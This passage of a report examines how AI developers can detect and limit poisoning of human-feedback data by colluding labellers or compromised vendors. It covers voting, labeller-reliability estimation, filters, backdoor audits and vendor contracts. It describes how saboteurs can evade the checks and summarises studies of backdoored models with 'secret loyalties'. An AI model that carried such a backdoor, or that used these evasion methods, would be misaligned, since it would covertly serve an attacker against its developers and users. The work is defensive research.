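If a ring made up 5% of the labellers, it would hold the majority on about 360 items in an order of 50,000 comparisons with panels of three, and on about 60 with panels of five. It couldn't choose which items those were. In the DPO experiment where corrupting 0.5% of comparisons was enough, the researchers had picked the most influential ones. In this order, 0.5% is 250 comparisons, and with panels of three the ring would control only about two of them. Corrupting comparisons at random took closer to 2%, which here is 1,000. Voting therefore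 defends against a small ring, but it is expensive. At 15 comparisons an hour and $55 an hour, labelling the order once costs about $183,000 in wages. Panels of three raise that to $550,000, and panels of five to more than $900,000.

Honest labellers' mistakes help the colluders. If each honest labeller is wrong on 20% of items, an honest panel of three reaches the wrong answer about 10% of the time. If a saboteur replaces one member, the figure rises to 36%, because the saboteur needs only one honest mistake to win the vote. A ring made up of 5% of the labellers that lied on every item would add about 2,000 wrong results to the order, though gold questions would probably catch people who lied that often.

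Voting protects the developer only if someone outside the attacker's control picks the panel. If a compromised vendor supplies every member of every panel, or a corrupt project lead chooses them, three votes give no more protection than one. The vendor could even have one person cast all three.

Voting also works only for tasks where two people can give the same answer. Two honest lawyers will never write the same rubric for a legal memo, so there are no matching answers to count. Rubrics and example answers are also where one labeller can do the most damage.

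### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

Majority voting counts a careless labeller's answer as much as an expert's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They designed the method for patient records, where several observers may disagree about the same patient, and labelling projects now use it widely.

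For work with two possible labels, 1 and 0, the model has three kinds of unknown number:

- p is the share of items whose true label is 1.
- α, for each labeller, is the chance of answering 1 when the truth is 1.
- β, for each labeller, is the chance of answering 0 when the truth is 0.

The model assumes that these rates stay constant and that, for a given true label, labellers make errors independently of each other. In preference data, a label of 1 could mean that the first answer is better.

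The calculation usually starts from the majority vote and then repeats two steps. The first, the E-step, holds the error rates fixed and estimates the probability ω that each item's true label is 1:

ω = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀)

L₁ is the probability of the observed answers if the truth is 1. It is the product of one factor per labeller: α if the labeller answered 1, and 1 − α if the labeller answered 0. L₀ is the probability of the same answers if the truth is 0, and its factors are 1 − β for each labeller who answered 1 and β for each who answered 0.

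Suppose p is 0.5. Ann has α = β = 0.9 and answers 1, while Ben and Cal have α = β = 0.6 and both answer 0. Then L₁ = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and L₀ = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so ω = 0.8. Under this method, Ann's answer is more likely to be correct, even though Ben and Cal outvoted her.

The second step, the M-step, holds the ω values fixed and updates the rates. A labeller's new α is the sum of ω over the items they marked 1, divided by the sum of ω over all their items. The new β is the sum of 1 − ω over the items they marked 0, divided by the sum of 1 − ω over all their items. The new p is the average ω. If Dee labelled four items whose ω values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and answered 1, 0, 0, 0, her α is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 and her β is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9, which means she misses many true 1s but rarely marks a true 0 as 1. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

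Someone who lies on every item is soon rated very low and loses all influence. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested related methods by adding up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. The two best methods, both based on probability, stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though their results became more erratic. A simpler weighted vote did worse than plain majority voting once saboteurs reached about 30%.

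A saboteur can exploit the method's weighting by labelling honestly most of the time. Suppose a saboteur has rates of 0.95 after months of good work, while two honest colleagues have rates of 0.75. The saboteur then falsely labels one chosen item 1, and both colleagues label it 0. With p at 0.5, ω is 0.68, so the method accepts the false label, which a plain majority vote would have rejected.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, found the same weakness in real labelling data. They simulated malicious workers who answered honestly on many items, and the Dawid–Skene method rated them highly reliable. In one dataset, 64 people judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine. Adding two malicious workers with 250 labels each, fewer than the average honest worker gave, changed more than 10% of the results. This was close to a worst case, since the simulated attackers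 could see everyone else's answers. In another dataset, with about 20 labels for each item, the attack changed at most about 2% of results, even with far more attackers.

Colluding labellers also break the assumption that errors are independent, and a developer can use this to find them. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes an algorithm that splits labellers into two groups based on how often each pair agrees. If the Dawid–Skene model is right, honest labellers' agreement rates follow a particular mathematical pattern that colluders' rates don't fit. To tell which group is honest, the developer must also know either that most labellers are honest or that one named person is. A trusted employee can serve as the named person by labelling some of the items, and the method can then work even when colluders outnumber honest labellers.

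In a simulation with 60 labellers and 5,000 items, the algorithm identified colluders almost perfectly when they corrupted half the items and labelled the rest truthfully. When they imitated honest labellers' ordinary errors and corrupted only a few items, the algorithm put all the labellers in one group and detected no colluders.

Comparing labellers' answers can expose collusion on many items but is unlikely to expose collusion on a few. In a rough calculation, two independent labellers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items. If they collude to give the same false answer on half the items, they agree on 91%, and the increase is obvious after a few hundred shared items. If they collude on only 2% of items, they agree on 82.4%. Even over 2,500 shared items, chance moves the agreement rate by about twice that 0.4-point increase.

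### Spot checks

The developer can also have its own staff check a random sample. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 250 of 50,000 comparisons and the developer checks 1%, or 500. Each corrupted comparison has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 are left out is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The sample therefore has about a 92% chance of including at least one.

A reviewer who checks a corrupted label still has to recognise it. A false preference between two decent answers and a rubric that gives slightly too many points for the wrong thing both look like matters of taste. If reviewers recognise only one bad item in ten, each corrupted comparison has a 99.9% chance of escaping detection, and the chance of catching at least one of the 250 falls to about 22%. To bring that back to 92%, reviewers would have to check 5,000 items instead of 500.

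False alarms make this worse. If reviewers also wrongly object to 2% of good items, a sample of 500 will produce about ten false objections and, on average, only 0.25 correct ones. The developer would have to investigate about 40 good labels for every corrupted one.

Checking a random sample is probably a poor way to detect a narrow attack. If only 60 of the 50,000 comparisons concern the border dispute, a specialist can read all of them in a day. A developer would do better to list the subjects on which a state might want to influence the model, check every comparison on those subjects, and use the random sample to find general sloppiness. Because a single bad label is nearly always a mistake, the developer would also need to check the same labeller's other work each time it found one.

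### Filtering a whole batch

Software can read every item, which human reviewers can't. In the LASR programme's 2025 experiments, which biased a model towards the United Kingdom or turkeys, Draganov and colleagues also tested three filters. The first used a language model to look for suspicious themes and remove matching items. The second looked for words that appeared unusually often, and the third looked for items whose meaning was unlike that of a trusted dataset. For comparison, they removed a tenth of the data at random.

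The filters did best on prompts the attackers had written to get the model to talk about turkeys. The meaning filter caught 68% of these while wrongly removing 1% of clean prompts. The word filter caught 32%, also with 1% false alarms, and the language model caught 19% with none. On similar prompts about the United Kingdom, no filter caught more than 11%. Turkeys appeared in 0.1% of the ordinary data and the United Kingdom in 2.2%, which may explain the difference. If so, a filter would easily catch corrupted prompts about a minor border dispute, even though a developer might not think to test the finished model on that topic.

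The three filters caught between 2% and 16% of the poisoned example answers, from which the researchers had removed explicit references to the target. Deleting items at random would have caught 10%.

A filter tuned on one kind of data can also fail badly on another. The researchers set the word filter to wrongly flag 10% of clean items, but it flagged 77.6% of a clean set of harmful requests of the sort developers use to teach models to refuse. A vendor's specialist work in chemistry or law would also look unusual next to everyday questions, so a developer would have to retune the filter for each type of order.

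*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger attack against stronger defences. The filters caught every item in a standard backdoor dataset built around an odd trigger word. On the paper's own poisoned data, which looked like ordinary short answers, no filter in the main comparison flagged more than 6%. The basic language-model judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned items, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. A judge prompted with the attack's exact method and target still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned items.

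The attack survived all 11 defences tried on the data. For example, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of tests after training on poisoned data with a tenth removed at random, and in 56% after the fully informed judge had filtered the data. Having another model reword every answer helped somewhat more. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the attack favouring Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped one of four attacks, but a developer wouldn't normally have such examples.

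This attack is a problem for filters, but one labeller would struggle to carry it out. In the main tests every item came from the attacker, and further tests showed that success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of items. The attacker would therefore need to control most of a dataset, as a compromised vendor might. The attack also relied on answers written by a language model, but finding such text wouldn't prove much, because labellers who paste in a chatbot's answers have made it common in vendors' work. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the samples, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would.

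The usual accuracy test for a reward model doesn't help much either, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned reward models agreed with people's real preferences about 72% of the time, the same as clean ones. Yet the poisoned models strongly favoured answers with the attacker's slant over the answers people had preferred.

### Comparing vendors

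A developer can send the same items to two vendors, or to one vendor and the developer's own staff, and compare the labels. This is the best check on a vendor that controls all its own panels, because an attacker who has compromised one vendor can't make another return matching labels.

Comparing vendors' labels to detect corruption requires a fair amount of data on each sensitive subject. Suppose honest labellers favour one side of a border dispute in 50% of comparisons and a compromised vendor's labellers favour it in 60%. With 100 comparisons from each vendor, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With 400 from each, the probability falls to about one in 200. If the developer's order contains only 60 comparisons on the subject, the developer has to commission more just for the test.

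A difference between two vendors' labels also doesn't show which vendor is at fault, or that either is. One vendor may recruit mainly in Kenya and another in the United States, and their labels may differ because people in the two countries have different views. Corrupted labels could also match across vendors, since labellers often work for more than one vendor and a ring with rented accounts at both could submit the same wrong labels to each.

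As a related precaution, Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest getting the reward model's data and the example answers from different sources, since a reward model trained on clean data seldom picked their slanted answers.

### Testing the finished model

The developer's last chance to detect corrupted labels is to test the trained model before release. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on the models from *Phantom Transfer*. Asking a model about its favourite things worked well when the bias was constant. A GPT-5 judge flagged these models as suspicious in 100% of tests, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model in 30%. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interrogates another, could barely tell poisoned models from clean ones. When the bias appeared only after a trigger, direct questioning did much worse, because the questions didn't contain the trigger.

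In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether an auditor could find the trigger. The auditor could examine the model's parameters and knew what sort of bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that use the model's internal calculations to search for suspicious inputs never found a planted trigger, though they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

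A much simpler method did better. The researchers added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list. A real auditor could try every token a model uses, but a two-token trigger could be any of 576 million pairs from a list of 24,000, and a list of tokens can't include an angry tone, which Dutta and colleagues used as a trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that poisoned models were often easy to trick into misbehaving in general, which could warn an auditor who never finds the trigger.

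A developer knows more than that auditor, because it has the model from before and after each round of training and can study what changed. Two papers from November 2026 tried this. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of the change in the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The backdoor replaced the site named in a web address with a false one, and the language model's first finding correctly described this substitution in all 40 cases.

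How useful these rates are depends on how rare sabotage is. If one update in 1,000 were backdoored, a developer would get about 26 false alarms for each real one. That might be acceptable, since each flag comes with a description that an engineer can check. More worryingly, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 when its instructions described the redirect as intended. Anyone who can edit those instructions can largely disable the check, so the developer has to protect them as carefully as the data.

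*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used a statistical test instead of a language model. The first version raised false alarms on two of six clean models because those two were trained with smaller steps. A corrected version flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still pass all six about 12% of the time. The models were also small, and the margin between clean and backdoored ones narrowed on models other than the one used to develop the test. Frontier developers train on many vendors' batches at once, which changes the weights in thousands of legitimate ways, and neither paper shows that a backdoor would still stand out among those changes.

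### Forethought's research agenda

Detection studies usually test one attack against one set of defences. Forethought, a research group concerned with the arrival of very capable AI, proposes a continuing contest instead in what it calls a rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). A red team tries to plant hidden behaviour in a model, and a blue team tries to catch it. The blue team commits to a set of methods, and the red team keeps trying, with more and more access to the training process, until it wins. The red team then keeps its attack unchanged while the blue team looks for a way to catch it.

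The main threat in the agenda is a "secret loyalty", where a model covertly serves one person or group, all the time or only after it receives a password. The agenda lists foreign powers among the possible attackers. Forethought thinks such an attack could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps build.

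The blue team's success depends on the developer's security, so the agenda sets out three situations. In Plan A, the developer prevents anyone from swapping the released model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In Plan B, the developer does the same but without the data record. In Plan C, the developer only audits the model, and Forethought suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were in this situation. Forethought would give about 55% of new research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan B gets the most because developers may not have complete records if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

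A tamper-proof record is less useful against a corrupt vendor than against a hacker. It would reveal data that someone had added without permission, but the developer would record a vendor's corrupted batch as an authorised delivery. If an audit later finds something strange, the developer can use the record to trace it to a vendor and a labeller, check everything else they supplied, and retrain without it.

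An attacker who knows how a filter works can keep adjusting the data until it passes, so Forethought suggests that developers restrict knowledge of their filters and audits, even internally. A vendor would then learn that the developer had rejected an item but not why, which would make it harder for honest labellers to improve.

The other idea is to remove a backdoor without finding it. The developer would plant ten passwords of its own, train the model to ignore them, and hope it also stopped responding to the attacker's. Forethought lists this as an open question. If it worked, it would matter more than another detector, because the developer wouldn't need to know that an attack had happened.

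### Why intent is hard to prove

A check may find a labeller whose answers are unusual for innocent reasons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists reasons why preference data is noisy without any attack: the task may be difficult, experts may be scarce, and labellers may differ systematically. Systematic differences are the hardest to distinguish from sabotage. A labeller who grew up on one side of the border dispute may sincerely prefer every answer that supports that side, and would then produce the same labels as someone paid by that side's government.

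A developer can't use disagreement rates to identify a saboteur who corrupts only a few labels. Suppose an honest labeller disagrees with the majority on 25% of items. A saboteur who would otherwise give the same labels but reverses 2% of them will disagree on 26%. Disagreement rates among honest labellers probably vary by several times that one-point difference, so the saboteur would not stand out.

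Carelessness is an unlikely explanation if one labeller's prompts keep including the same odd phrase, always next to a harmful answer marked as better, or if people with no apparent connection make identical mistakes on the same few items. Even then, the labels suggest only that somebody acted deliberately. Evidence that a state was behind it would have to come from payments, messages or login records, which the vendor, banks or police hold and the developer usually doesn't.

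A developer can leave suspicious data out of training without proving intent or accusing anyone. But if it routinely discards labels that differ from the majority's, it will also discard honest minority views and the labels of an expert who noticed an error everyone else missed.

Developers can instead train in a way that tolerates some false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that most earlier work of this kind on fixed preference datasets dealt with random errors, and proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of deliberately flipped labels. These methods don't require anyone to decide whether a particular labeller lied. But they are designed for an attacker who can only reverse rankings, and most of the successful backdoors came from attackers who could also write the prompts or the answers.

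## How can developers vet vendors and limit the harm one worker can do?

Checks on finished labels often miss a careful saboteur, so developers also need to limit who works on their data and how much any one person can see or change. They can do a good deal about a single bribed labeller, but much less about a vendor whose owner or project leads are working for a state. Contracts also can't stop a labeller from photographing a screen.

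### What developers ask of vendors

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) and *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026) apply to its suppliers in general, and the code has a section on labelling work. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is a standard contract for companies that sell it services, with a clause for crowd work. The largest vendors may have privately negotiated different terms.

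| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | Must accept equally strict security terms; the vendor names critical ones, and their countries, if asked | Need Anthropic's written consent |
| Change of owner | Immediate notice, but only for vendors with bulk sensitive data about Americans, and only if the new owner has ties to a listed country | Notice within 30 days after the change |
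| Checks on workers | Identity and background checks, plus OpenAI's own checks if it wants them | Background checks on anyone who handles protected information |
| Inspection | Yearly independent audit; OpenAI may review records and premises | Yearly outside attempts to break in; Anthropic may examine the work at any time |
| Security incidents | Notice within 48 hours, even of a suspected incident | Notice within 48 hours of discovery |
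| Corrupted data | The vendor must preserve the data's integrity and keep records of its origin | The work must meet the specification; no specific rule on false labels |

None of these documents gives the number of checks either company has carried out or the number of vendors that failed one. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, add little. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards* quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic promises to use only data platforms that follow the worker standards in its contracts. The quoted passage doesn't set out those standards or explain how Anthropic enforces them.

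Vendors' own accounts of their security are mostly about hacking. In a statement on its breach, Mercor (2026) says it has since audited the outside software it uses, begun changing its credentials regularly, tightened its cloud and network rules, brought in independent testers and set up round-the-clock monitoring. These are sensible responses to the way the hackers got in, but none of them deals with who Mercor's labellers are, what they can see, or how long the company keeps their passports and interviews.

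### Before signing

A developer first needs to know who controls the vendor. OpenAI's ownership rule excludes a vendor if listed countries, or people and companies tied to them, hold half of it or more. A vendor would still pass if one of those countries held 49%. Meta's stake in Scale was that size, and it was enough to make some of Scale's other customers leave. Anthropic can end its contract at any time, but it may learn of a sale a month late, and a new owner could copy everything in that month. Buyers often insist on secrecy until a deal closes, so vendors may be unable to give advance warning, but they could promise to tell the developer on the day it closes. Ownership checks can expose a vendor that a state has bought or founded, but they don't help if officials put pressure on an honest owner.

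The vendor's other customers matter too, because their secrets are stored on the same systems. Both developers have rules about conflicts of interest, but neither bans vendors from working for rivals. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) is stricter with individuals, forbidding them to do similar work for another frontier developer during the contract and for up to six months afterwards. A vendor with four rival clients could leak far more than one consultant, but a developer that demanded exclusivity would have few vendors to choose from. A developer may not get a full list of a vendor's other clients, because Anthropic restricts vendors from naming it as a customer and its competitors probably do the same.

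Rules on subcontractors are meant to prevent chains like the Chinese one in which the price per item fell to a few yuan. Anthropic's consent rule depends on vendors obeying it, and a vendor that passes off padding as expert work is unlikely to ask permission. A developer can check for undisclosed subcontractors by requiring every labeller to log in to the developer's own system, where it would see anyone it doesn't recognise.

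OpenAI also bars vendors from using labellers who live in countries under comprehensive American sanctions, places the State Department tells Americans not to visit, or regions with active fighting. As of its last update, in June 2025, the rule excluded labellers in Russia, Iran and North Korea, but barred those in China only from work involving bulk sensitive data about Americans. A location rule makes it harder for some governments to reach a labeller directly, but it does little about rented accounts, whose users already hide where they are, or about labellers with relatives in a barred country.

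Security audits probably reassure buyers more than they should. OpenAI accepts a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over several months. The audit can find that former workers still have access to client files. It doesn't test whether labellers answer honestly, and its value depends on the auditor.

A developer also has to decide how strong an attacker the vendor should be able to resist. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Level 1 should hold against amateurs, level 2 against professionals looking for an easy target, level 3 against criminal groups and insiders, level 4 against the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 against those states' highest-priority operations.

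Mercor was probably below level 3 in March 2026, since criminals got in. A vendor would struggle to reach level 4 or 5 because hundreds of labellers have to read a set of guidelines to follow it, whereas developers can keep model weights on a few machines that almost nobody can copy from. A developer that fears a state's best efforts should therefore decide what never to send to a vendor, because a longer security questionnaire won't raise the vendor to those levels.

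In its guidance on workers' welfare, Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit whose members include AI companies, suggests asking how many workers left the vendor in the past year, and how many of them quit or were dismissed. High turnover is a warning about working conditions. It also means that many people have read clients' instructions and no longer have a job there to lose.

### Checking workers more than once

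OpenAI requires vendors to verify workers' identities and, where local law allows, to run background checks. These checks catch some forged papers and some people with a record of fraud, but they do little about rented accounts, because the accounts' real owners pass them.

Repeating identity checks at random helps vendors catch people who rent accounts. If a vendor requires a live check on one working day in twenty, chosen at random, a renter who can't get the account's owner to help has about a 64% chance of facing one within 20 working days. An owner who takes half the earnings may be willing to help, but then has to be available every day, which makes the account more expensive and harder to run at scale. Vendors seem to be getting stricter. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the platform had started banning many more people and investigating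 the groups that trade accounts.

Qualifications need a separate check, ideally with the university or licensing body that issued them, followed by a live conversation between the applicant and someone in the same field. This would stop a programmer posing as a doctor, but not a real doctor placed by an intelligence service. No check at hiring can find a bribe offered later.

Time is a bigger obstacle to checking labellers than cost. Assuming a check costs $50, checking all 200 labellers on the earlier order of 50,000 comparisons would cost $10,000, or about 5% of the $183,000 in wages. But Katya's induction call for her second project at Mercor came 45 minutes after she signed, which left no time to check with a university.

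### Limiting what one labeller can see and change

OpenAI requires vendors to give each person only the access their job needs, review that access at least every quarter and remove it within one working day when someone leaves. These rules would have prevented much of the exposure at Scale, where a link kept working for people who had left. They protect against theft by former workers and by people on other projects. However, a bribed labeller assigned to the project can still see its guidelines, because labellers need them to do the work.

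Hiding the client's name makes it harder for a recruiter to work out which labellers to approach. This gives only limited protection, because labellers can share what they know with each other and may recognise a model from its writing style.

Assigning tasks at random protects against sabotage better than letting labellers choose their own. If 60 of a project's 50,000 comparisons concern a border dispute, a labeller who can choose tasks could take all 60. If software assigns them randomly among 200 labellers, each gets 0.3 of them on average. The developer should run that software itself, because otherwise a corrupt project lead could override it. Random assignment also fails when the pool is small. If a project has only six qualified chemists, each still handles about a sixth of the work.

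Spreading the work over many people also makes bribery riskier for the state. A state that needs 1,000 false comparisons, and wants each accomplice to lie on at most a fifth of their work, must recruit two labellers if 20 share the order and 20 if 200 do. If one labeller in five would report an approach, the chance that nobody reports it is 64% when the state approaches two people and about 1% when it approaches 20, even if everyone who keeps quiet agrees to help. A state that rents accounts avoids this risk, so the developer also needs identity checks.

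Spreading work across more labellers also makes theft more likely. If each labeller has a 1% chance of selling the guidelines, the chance that at least one will is about 18% with 20 labellers and 87% with 200. A developer can't minimise both the risk of theft and the harm one worker can do, but it can vary the number of labellers by task. Ordinary comparisons reveal little, so a large group can do them. Rubrics and specifications reveal a lot, so a small group of well-vetted people should handle them, and someone at the developer should read every item.

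Controlled devices protect against theft and malicious software. OpenAI tells vendors to centrally manage every computer that handles its data and to restrict portable storage, which is hard to do in an industry where people like Katya use their own computers. Sending workers laptops doesn't fully solve the problem either, as North Korea's laptop farms have shown.

Developers can avoid some of this by having labellers work on the developer's own platform, so that instructions and labels are never stored on the vendor's systems. Mercor says many of its customers use this arrangement, and credits it with keeping the breach's effect on customers' information "very limited". Mercor has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. The arrangement protects against a hacked vendor and leaks from shared documents, but workers can still photograph their screens with a phone.

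For sensitive subjects, a developer can also buy example answers and comparisons from different vendors. A state would then have to compromise two companies to carry out the two-stage attack that worked in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. However, each extra vendor is another company that can leak the method.

### Signed records of who made each item

The most detailed official advice on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends digital signatures for training data, specifically including human feedback. A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

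If this advice were applied to a vendor's work, the labeller would sign each label. A reviewer who changed a label would sign the new version, and both versions would go into a database that lets people add entries but not alter or delete them. The developer would check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the NSA advises stopping the training and auditing the whole database for changes.

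This would expose a hacker who altered labels after delivery, and would tie a corrupt reviewer's changes to that reviewer. It wouldn't catch a bribed labeller's false label, because the signature would be genuine, or a false label from a rented account, because the signature identifies the account, not the person using it. If the vendor holds everyone's keys, a corrupt manager could sign as any of them, so the developer should issue the keys and link them to its own identity checks. Signing the guidelines too would address the problem of editable documents at Scale, because labellers' software could refuse any version the developer hadn't signed.

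The NSA also suggests that buyers consider asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though a vendor that has never checked its data could honestly sign this. OpenAI's code goes further. It requires records showing where data came from, and forbids suppliers to falsify its origin or hide the use of a model to produce it.

Some official advice would work poorly against a patient saboteur. The NSA says that slow changes in a model's performance probably reflect natural drift in its inputs, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. But a state that wants a backdoor would try to avoid any visible change. When there are few poisoned examples, the agency also recommends adding clean data to outnumber them, but experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this barely helps. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, which may explain why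 it covers suppliers' workers so briefly.

### After an incident

Both developers require vendors to report incidents within 48 hours. OpenAI's definition of an incident includes suspected unauthorised alteration of its data. Read literally, this would require a vendor to report every rented account that had been used on an OpenAI project. Most of those reports would concern underpaid workers, but a developer that received them all could notice that several closed accounts had worked on the same rubric. Coinbase made a similar connection between cases only after its blackmailer wrote to it.

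When a report comes in, the developer should first stop using the vendor's recent data and preserve the evidence. Anthropic requires vendors to keep access logs for at least 90 days, but a developer may not find a backdoor until months after the batch arrived, when the logs may already have been deleted. Anthropic's contract also requires the vendor to return and destroy Anthropic's material when the contract ends, so Anthropic should collect copies of everything relevant before then.

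If each item carries a labeller's signature, the developer can next set aside that person's work, have trusted staff relabel a sample, and check the work of others on the project for the same pattern. Without signatures, it may have to set aside the vendor's entire output.

If a model has already been trained on the data, the surest remedy is to go back to the copy saved before the bad batch and train again without it. This takes little work if the batch was the last one before release, but after an early batch the developer has to repeat every later stage. The developer could instead train further on clean data, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this removes a backdoor or only switches it off.

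The contract may not cover the harm a worker does. Anthropic's standard terms cap most claims at the fees it has paid or owes, exclude indirect losses, and lift the limits for fraud and for breaches of the confidentiality and security terms. Suppose a vendor earns $2 million for a batch that spoils $20 million of training. Anthropic could claim without limit if the labelling guidelines had leaked. But if a bribed labeller had corrupted the labels, the vendor would probably argue that it had only delivered faulty work and owed at most $2 million. Anthropic could reply that the security terms require vendors to protect the integrity of its information as well as its secrecy. A clause explicitly covering corrupted labels would avoid this dispute.

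Honest labellers also lose money when a developer freezes a project. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes a fair rule that Google DeepMind adopted. Researchers may not reject large numbers of tasks without a reason, and must pay workers for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. A developer that follows this rule can quarantine data on weak evidence without punishing the workers who labelled it.

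Losing the customer is the heaviest penalty a vendor faces. Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor as part of a security review, according to the security news site teiss. Mercor nevertheless said in a June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, a group that presumably excludes Meta.

### Who does the checking

Developers are hiring people who know how intelligence services work. Anthropic hired nine employees for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs (cited in Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs at AI companies pay $200,000 to $500,000, and one security executive said demand exceeds the supply of experienced people.

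Much of this effort seems to go into watching the developers' own staff. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve this work, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Anthropic also warned investors that people seek jobs there under false identities and that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees. Neither article mentions anyone whose job is to protect labelling vendors.

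Anthropic's 56 hires over three years are few compared with the roughly 30,000 people who work through Mercor in a given week. A handful of specialists could still help by investigating the reports that vendors send and interviewing the people who lead sensitive projects. Vendors could also employ their own specialists, although at these salaries the cost would be noticeable for a company the size of Surge, which has about 110 employees.

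American military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call this help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

### Making bribes and threats less effective

Decent pay won't outbid a state, but it gives labellers more to lose if they are caught. Steady work may protect a project more than a higher rate does. A labeller earning $55 an hour would lose $880 if caught with two days of work left, but about $57,000 if caught with six months left on a contract.

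Current standards for pay and conditions are low. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores online work platforms out of ten on these and similar points, gave nine platforms a score of 2 or less, though some of the nine sell translation or research services instead of labelling. OpenAI requires suppliers to pay on time and obey minimum-wage laws, which guarantees little where the legal minimum is very low.

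Labellers also need a safe way to report attempts to bribe or coerce them. OpenAI requires suppliers to provide confidential channels that platform workers can use, and forbids retaliation. It also accepts anonymous reports directly, which matters when a labeller suspects their own manager. But the client's name is often hidden as another security measure, so many labellers don't know they are working for OpenAI and have no reason to look for its hotline. Developers could solve this with a shared channel, run by an outside body, that every vendor advertises on every project.

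Even a modest rise in reporting would help. If one labeller in five reports being approached, a recruiter who approaches three has a 51% chance of going unreported. If two in five do, the chance falls to 22%. Vendors could encourage reports by paying a reward and promising not to dismiss anyone who takes a first payment and then comes forward. They could make the same promise to people who rent accounts, since a state could otherwise use the rental to blackmail them.

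A labeller whose parents have been threatened by a government needs more help than a hotline can provide. The vendor could quietly move the labeller to harmless work at the same pay, offer a lawyer and a police contact, and keep the reason secret, since the government might infer from a sudden dismissal that the labeller had reported the threat. Partnership on AI advises developers to ask what options workers have if they want to change projects. If changing projects is routine, a threatened labeller can leave a sensitive one without explaining why. None of the developers' policies described here sets out help for labellers under pressure from a state.

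Excluding people by nationality would be a poor substitute for vetting them by role. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 labellers, 500 of them from one country, and a state recruits one in 1,000 of those and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Banning the 500 would remove half a recruit on average and leave about one, while excluding nearly 500 honest workers. The ban would also give the state more reason to recruit people of other nationalities. OpenAI's code also requires suppliers to offer equal opportunities regardless of national origin. It would be better to vet people according to what they can see and change, so that someone who approves rubrics gets close attention whatever their nationality.

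### What these controls cost

Monitoring is the most intrusive of these measures. OpenAI requires suppliers to disclose it and keep it proportionate, which is hard to reconcile with software that photographs a labeller's screen at home. Vetting creates files that are worth stealing, as the Mercor breach showed. Sharing those files adds legal risk, as shown by the lawsuit over Mercor's alleged sharing of background checks. Mercor denies the allegations in the lawsuits, according to teiss. OpenAI nevertheless reserves the right to request information for its own checks on vendors' workers. It would usually be enough for a vendor to confirm that a worker passed, and when, and then delete the documents.

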